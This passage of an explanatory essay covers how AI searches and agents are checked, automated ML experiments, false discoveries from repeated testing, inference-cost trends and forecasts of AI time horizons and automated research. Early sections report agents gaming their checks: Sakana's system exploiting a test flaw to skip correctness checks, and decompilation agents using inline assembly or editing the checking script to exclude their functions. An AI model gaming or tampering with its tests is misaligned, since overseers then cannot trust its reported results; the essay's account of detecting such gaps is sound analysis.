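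Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that a project's tests may be too strict because programmers wrote them to confirm one particular solution. METR's study found little of this. The maintainers reviewed AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid changes for only one issue.

### Searches that exploit the test

A search can also find ways to pass a test without doing the task. The Tokyo company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. The system used language models and evolutionary search to write *kernels*, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. A test measured each kernel's speed and compared its output with that of a program known to be correct. Sakana reported that the system had made common operations 10 to 100 times faster.

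Users soon found that some of the reported speed-ups were not real. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the test's memory handling that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and it strengthened the test. A kernel that skips the calculation can easily be faster than any that performs it, so a search for speed will favour the broken ones. This is over-optimisation against a score calculated by an ordinary program rather than by a learned model.

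CodeReport Global reports that agents in Heumann's decompilation project similarly tried to get past the byte comparison. Some used inline assembly, which puts low-level processor instructions directly into the source code. Copying the original instructions this way can produce the right bytes without reconstructing any readable source. Other agents edited the checking script to leave out their functions.

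Heumann's team moved the check to a separate automatic system and added a safeguard that detected changes to the script. That prevents tampering, but it would not stop an agent from using inline assembly, because the bytes really would match. Developers need a separate rule against inline assembly, and they may think of it only after an agent has used the trick. Reading a sample of the accepted results, especially the best ones, is a simple way to find these gaps.

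### Automated machine-learning experiments

Machine learning research can use a numerical score as its check, since the aim is often to make a model more accurate or faster to train. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, published autoresearch, a system in which an agent edits the 630-line program that trains a small language model. The agent then trains the model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text it was not trained on. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves and undoes it otherwise.

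The score is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text, so lower is better. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* gives the results of two sessions, both of which started at 0.9979. One reached 0.9773 after 89 experiments. The other reached 0.9697 after 126, but it had started by applying changes from an earlier session.

Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that, in a longer run, the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a model with twice as many layers. This cut the time needed to train the model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or by 11 percent. Together, the changes therefore still helped at a somewhat larger scale, but the result does not show how much each one contributed or whether they would help a model thousands of times larger.

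Kahn also reports that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on a model of company data and got a 19 percent improvement from 37 experiments. Some critics said that Karpathy had largely rediscovered AutoML, a group of older methods that automatically adjust a model's design and settings. Karpathy replied that a language model can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online.

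In a Hacker News discussion, one participant asked how autoresearch would compare with a standard tuning method given the same number of five-minute experiments. Karpathy answered that an agent can narrow down a good setting step by step instead of trying many values at once, but he gave no measurements. He also agreed that many of the agent's changes only adjusted existing settings, and found that the models seemed unwilling to pursue a research direction creatively. So far, there is evidence that agents can make many useful small improvements to a training program, but much less evidence about whether they would find a new training method.

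Another participant noticed that the last improvement in one of Karpathy's charts came from changing the random seed from 42 to 137. The seed determines the random numbers used in training, including the model's starting parameters. Some seeds give slightly better results by luck, and the agent had recorded one of these lucky results as progress. Seed 137 did not help when the agent tried it again in a later session.

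### How repeated tests produce false discoveries

When changing the random seed improves a result, the improvement is obviously luck, because nobody expects one seed to be better than another in general. Luck can also make a plausible change look useful, and this becomes a bigger problem as the number of experiments grows.

Suppose an agent tries 1,000 changes, of which 20 help. The test detects 80 percent of the helpful changes, and 5 percent of the useless ones pass by luck. The agent then accepts 16 helpful changes and 49 useless ones, so only about a quarter of the changes it accepts help. The same arithmetic applies to a checker that accepts wrong programs.

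Testing each of the 65 accepted changes a second time, independently, would take only 65 more experiments. About 13 helpful changes and 2 useless ones would pass, so about 84 percent of the remaining changes would be helpful.

Luck also inflates the best result. If none of the changes has any effect and the errors follow a bell curve, the best of 10 will look better than average by about 1.5 standard deviations, and the best of 1,000 by about 3.2. If the agent then compares every new experiment with the best score so far, and that score was too good by 0.002, the agent will tend to reject a real improvement of 0.001.

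The second test has to use different text. Repeating an experiment with new random seeds shows whether the result came from luck in training, but not whether the change merely suits the text used for testing. If that text contains many sports reports, a change that helps only with sports reports will keep passing, whatever the seed. Each time the agent uses the score to make a choice, it also fits the model a little more closely to that text, even though the model never trains on it.

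Researchers can guard against this by setting aside text that the agent never sees and using it only for the final comparison. If they used it repeatedly to choose between changes, it would become part of the search. Karpathy's larger model served partly as a second test. If most of the 20 changes had seemed to help only by luck, the gain would probably have been much smaller or absent in the larger model, which was twice as deep.

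### When the check takes weeks or years

An agent can repeat a five-minute training run many times, but not a laboratory experiment that takes two weeks. Language models can propose hypotheses about proteins or drugs far faster than laboratories can test them.

The Virtual Lab, which researchers at Stanford University and their colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, shows how few candidates may survive. It is a team of language-model agents with different scientific specialities, working under high-level guidance from a human researcher. The agents designed a procedure for modifying nanobodies, small antibody fragments, to attach to newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The procedure scored possible changes with several existing computer models of proteins and produced 92 designs for laboratory testing.

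Two of the 92 nanobodies, about 2 percent, bound better to a recent variant while still binding strongly to the original virus. The experiments also found other nanobodies that bound to the virus. A 2 percent success rate may be very good for such a problem, since random changes to a protein usually don't improve it. But binding in the laboratory is an early check and does not establish that a nanobody would be safe or effective as a treatment.

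When experiments are the bottleneck, more hypotheses help only if the system can identify which ones to test. Suppose a model proposes 10,000 candidates a day, of which one in 1,000 would work, and a laboratory can test 100 a week. If the laboratory picks candidates at random, it will find one that works about every ten weeks. Proposing 100,000 a day would make no difference. If screening with a computer model raises the share of tested candidates that work to one in 50, the laboratory will find about two a week.

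The computer model is then a partial check. When it overrates a candidate, the laboratory may not discover the mistake for weeks. The laboratory's results can improve the model, but 100 results a week provide much less feedback than the millions of games a Go program can play against itself.

The time needed for experiments also limits how much faster research can become. If thinking takes a time T and experiments take a time E, a system that thinks k times as fast reduces the total to

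T/k + E

For a project with one year of thinking and four years of experiments, unlimited thinking speed would save at most a year if the experiments stayed the same. Insight can save more time by making some experiments unnecessary. If a researcher correctly rules out three of four possible causes of a disease beforehand, the laboratory has only one left to confirm. Running experiments in parallel also saves time, but only when none depends on the results of another.

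Clinical trials have a minimum length as well. A trial that measures whether patients survive for two years needs at least two years after the last patient joins. Better predictions could prevent many trials of drugs that don't work. An earlier sign of benefit, such as a smaller tumour, can sometimes replace survival as the measure, but regulators then need evidence that the sign predicts survival, which can only come from following patients long enough to measure both.

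## What budgets can be afforded, and what forecasts can assume

A search that costs too much today may be affordable in a few years, because computation gets cheaper and newer models need less of it to reach the same result. But each improvement usually needs more search than the last. Whether the next one becomes affordable depends on which grows faster, the amount of search a budget buys or the amount the task requires.

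### Prices fall while bills rise

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculates what it cost to run each model on three tests, by multiplying token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens the model used. This total reflects cost better than the price per token, since a model with cheap tokens may write many more of them. The paper then estimates how fast the price of a given score fell, counting only models that improved on earlier ones in score or price.

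| Test | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (mock competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software estimate rests on 13 data points, and its range includes a price increase. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall in price to better algorithms, broadly defined to include training data and model design. Cheaper hardware and competition between providers account for the rest.

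Meanwhile, the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends can hold at once. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next gain in score takes a hundred times as much computation, the new best model costs ten times as much to run as the previous one.

Some of the measured progress therefore came from higher spending. With price held constant, GPQA-Diamond scores improved only about half as fast, and progress on the other two tests slowed by less than a fifth. These are only statistical associations. Adjusting for price made no difference among the seven models that set GPQA-Diamond records, but seven models are too few to separate the effect of price from that of time.

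### Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply

Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the bills will have to keep rising, because reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning, and users get most of the benefit only if they pay for longer outputs. In a series of posts, Ord (2025) divided the gains on three tests into the improvement at a given output length, which Ord credited to the training itself, and the further improvement from longer outputs. Longer outputs accounted for 82, 63 and 92 percent of the gains.

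Ord also estimates how much training it would take to get the same gains without longer outputs, using two charts of AIME scores against compute that OpenAI published with its o1 model. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while increasing reinforcement learning 100-fold raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half as many points. Going from 20 to 80 percent through training would therefore take twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much training. A later chart, discussed in another version of the essay, *How well does RL scale*, is consistent with this estimate, with the score rising from about 26 to 88 percent as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold across o1 and o3.

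Such increases were possible because developers had started with very little reinforcement learning. Suppose it used 0.01 percent as much compute as the rest of training. Multiplying it by 10,000 would only double the total. Doing so again would make the total about 5,000 times larger, which no developer could pay for. Ord concludes that most further gains from this kind of training will require many times more reasoning tokens, which will raise the cost of each use of the model.

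Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of this argument. For tasks that a model can already solve with enough inference compute, using more often seems more efficient than further reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also lets models solve some tasks that no amount of inference compute would have solved before, so the exchange rate of 10,000 to 100 cannot apply to every task.

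The first of the reply's two objections is that the cost of any particular capability falls over time. Reaching about 27 percent on the FrontierMath test took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025, but only about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. Benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work.

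The second objection is that the data are thin. OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and small differences in how one reads them change the estimate a lot. Using the four scores above without rounding the slope to a half gives about 4,000 times as much training instead of 10,000. Developers have probably also made reinforcement learning more efficient since o1. Epoch AI cites an experiment, at much smaller scale, in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO.

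The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different buyers. A buyer with a fixed task can wait for the price to fall, while one who always wants the best available result faces the rising bills that Gundlach and colleagues measured. If no model can yet solve a buyer's problem, falling prices help only by allowing a larger search for the same money.

### A worked forecast

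These rates can be combined into a simple forecast. Suppose a model scores 50 percent on a test when each task costs $10, and a user needs 80 percent. Each tenfold increase in compute adds g points. Every year, hardware makes compute h times cheaper, better models do the same work with m times less compute, and the user spends s times as much. Then

years to reach 80 percent = 30 / (g × log₁₀(h × m × s))

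For h, hardware prices fall 30 percent a year, the figure Gundlach and colleagues use, so a dollar buys 1.43 times as much compute each year. For g, 6 points is close to the average that McFadyen and colleagues measured on Humanity's Last Exam. The other values are assumptions, but a sevenfold yearly rise in spending is within the range for record-setting models, and a threefold gain in efficiency matches the estimate for algorithms.

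| Points per tenfold compute (g) | Model efficiency (m) | Spending growth (s) | Years to 80% | Cost per task by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | no change | 7 times a year | 5.0 | $168,000 |
| 3 | no change | 7 times a year | 10.0 | $2.8 billion |
| 6 | 3 times a year | 7 times a year | 3.4 | $7,300 |
| 3 | 3 times a year | 7 times a year | 6.8 | $5.3 million |
| 6 | 3 times a year | 2 times a year | 5.4 | $410 |
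| 6 | 3 times a year | no change | 7.9 | $10 |

The first row puts the threshold at the end of 2031, but only if someone pays $168,000 for a task that costs $10 today, which few people would do. Halving the slope doubles the wait and squares the factor by which spending has to grow, from about 17,000 to about 280 million. A date that depends on rapidly rising spending is therefore very sensitive to the slope. If the budget runs out before then, the system won't reach the threshold by the date in the table.

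Better models have the opposite effect. The first and fifth rows give nearly the same date, but in the fifth, efficiency gains replace most of the additional spending and the final cost is about 400 times lower. Even with no growth in spending, the user reaches the target in about eight years. It therefore matters a great deal whether the recent fall in prices continues.

The formula also assumes a straight line, which real scores may not follow. If g drops from 6 to 3 once the score passes 65 percent, the wait in the first row grows from 5 years to 7.5. If the score levels off at 75 percent, no budget reaches the target with that model. A new model could raise that ceiling or add points at every budget. An immediate gain of 10 points would shorten the first row's wait to 3.3 years and lower the final cost to about $6,600. Forecasters can't read any of this from the early part of a curve,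 so they should give a range of slopes and state the budget they assume.

### Success half the time

The most widely used forecasts extrapolate the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, rather than a score. METR times skilled people on each task, has an AI agent attempt it several times, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the time people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the *50 percent time horizon* as the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the time agents spend, and agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

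*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. An early-2026 forecast, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending, but no slowdown had appeared by November. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra writes that by March she considered her January forecast, a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to that January forecast, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

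The doubling time of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Success half the time is far from reliability. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But METR's fitted curve allows a rough calculation. On this curve, each doubling of task length lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by the same amount. For GPT-5, a model from 2025, METR's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.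 The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 80 percent and 99 to 1 at 99 percent, so

50% horizon / 99% horizon = (137 / 25)^(ln 99 / ln 4) ≈ 280

GPT-5's 99 percent horizon would then be about 30 seconds. If the same ratio applied to a model with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours, that model would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person about 6 minutes or less. At the current rate of growth, the 99 percent horizon would reach 27 hours about 29 months after the 50 percent horizon did.

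A different curve assumes that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. Under that assumption, a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would imply a 99 percent horizon of about 23 minutes. This curve fits GPT-5 less well, since it predicts an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes and the measured one is 25. The first curve also has a problem at short task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Both 99 percent estimates fall in this range, where task length predicts little about success.

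Repeated attempts with a sound checker raise reliability only on tasks that the model sometimes solves. METR found that, among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would have raised its success rate to about two thirds, but no higher.

Performance on test tasks can also differ from performance at work. METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and mostly concern software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, as Naam discusses,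 which would make the gap look larger than it is. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a separate test that Epoch AI ran on its own work, in which none of the six models tried, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

### Can compute replace research judgement?

Every price trend above would change if AI systems took over AI research, since they might find better algorithms much faster than people do. Forecasts of automated AI research differ on how much computation can make up for weak *research judgement*, or research taste, which is the ability to choose experiments likely to be informative.

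Economists describe such trade-offs with an *elasticity of substitution*. In a simple version, let J be the quality of judgement and C the amount of compute, both equal to 1 today, and let

progress = (½J^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ determines how well one can replace the other. The table shows what happens when compute grows and judgement stays the same.

| How well compute replaces judgement | Progress with 100 times the compute | Progress with unlimited compute |
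|---|---|---|
| Completely (ρ = 1) | 50 times | no limit |
| Partly (ρ close to 0) | 10 times | no limit |
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 1.98 times | 2 times |

The right value probably varies with the kind of research. Compute can replace judgement more easily in five-minute experiments like Karpathy's than in training runs that cost millions of dollars each.

Some forecasters expect automation soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 if developers do not deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives a date of July or September 2027, and other methods give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028.

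Their main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

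Naam's comparison supports the sceptical side. If models can dependably complete only short tasks in real research, extrapolations from benchmarks will predict automation too early. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations implied. Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic has not published comparable data.

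More direct tests of judgement have so far supported the sceptics. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI has helped more on tasks with a clear measure of success. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to speed up a program for training models. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

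Neither side's estimate measures ρ. When Lifland and colleagues fit their full model to METR's figure, the result implies that AI's research taste already roughly matched a median researcher's in September 2026. But this estimate comes from the speed of progress. Progress could double because AI chooses better experiments, or because it carries out people's choices faster, and only the first would show that its judgement is improving. A laboratory could tell these two causes apart by having researchers and AI models choose from the same list of proposed experiments, running every experiment on the list, and comparing how many of each group's choices worked.
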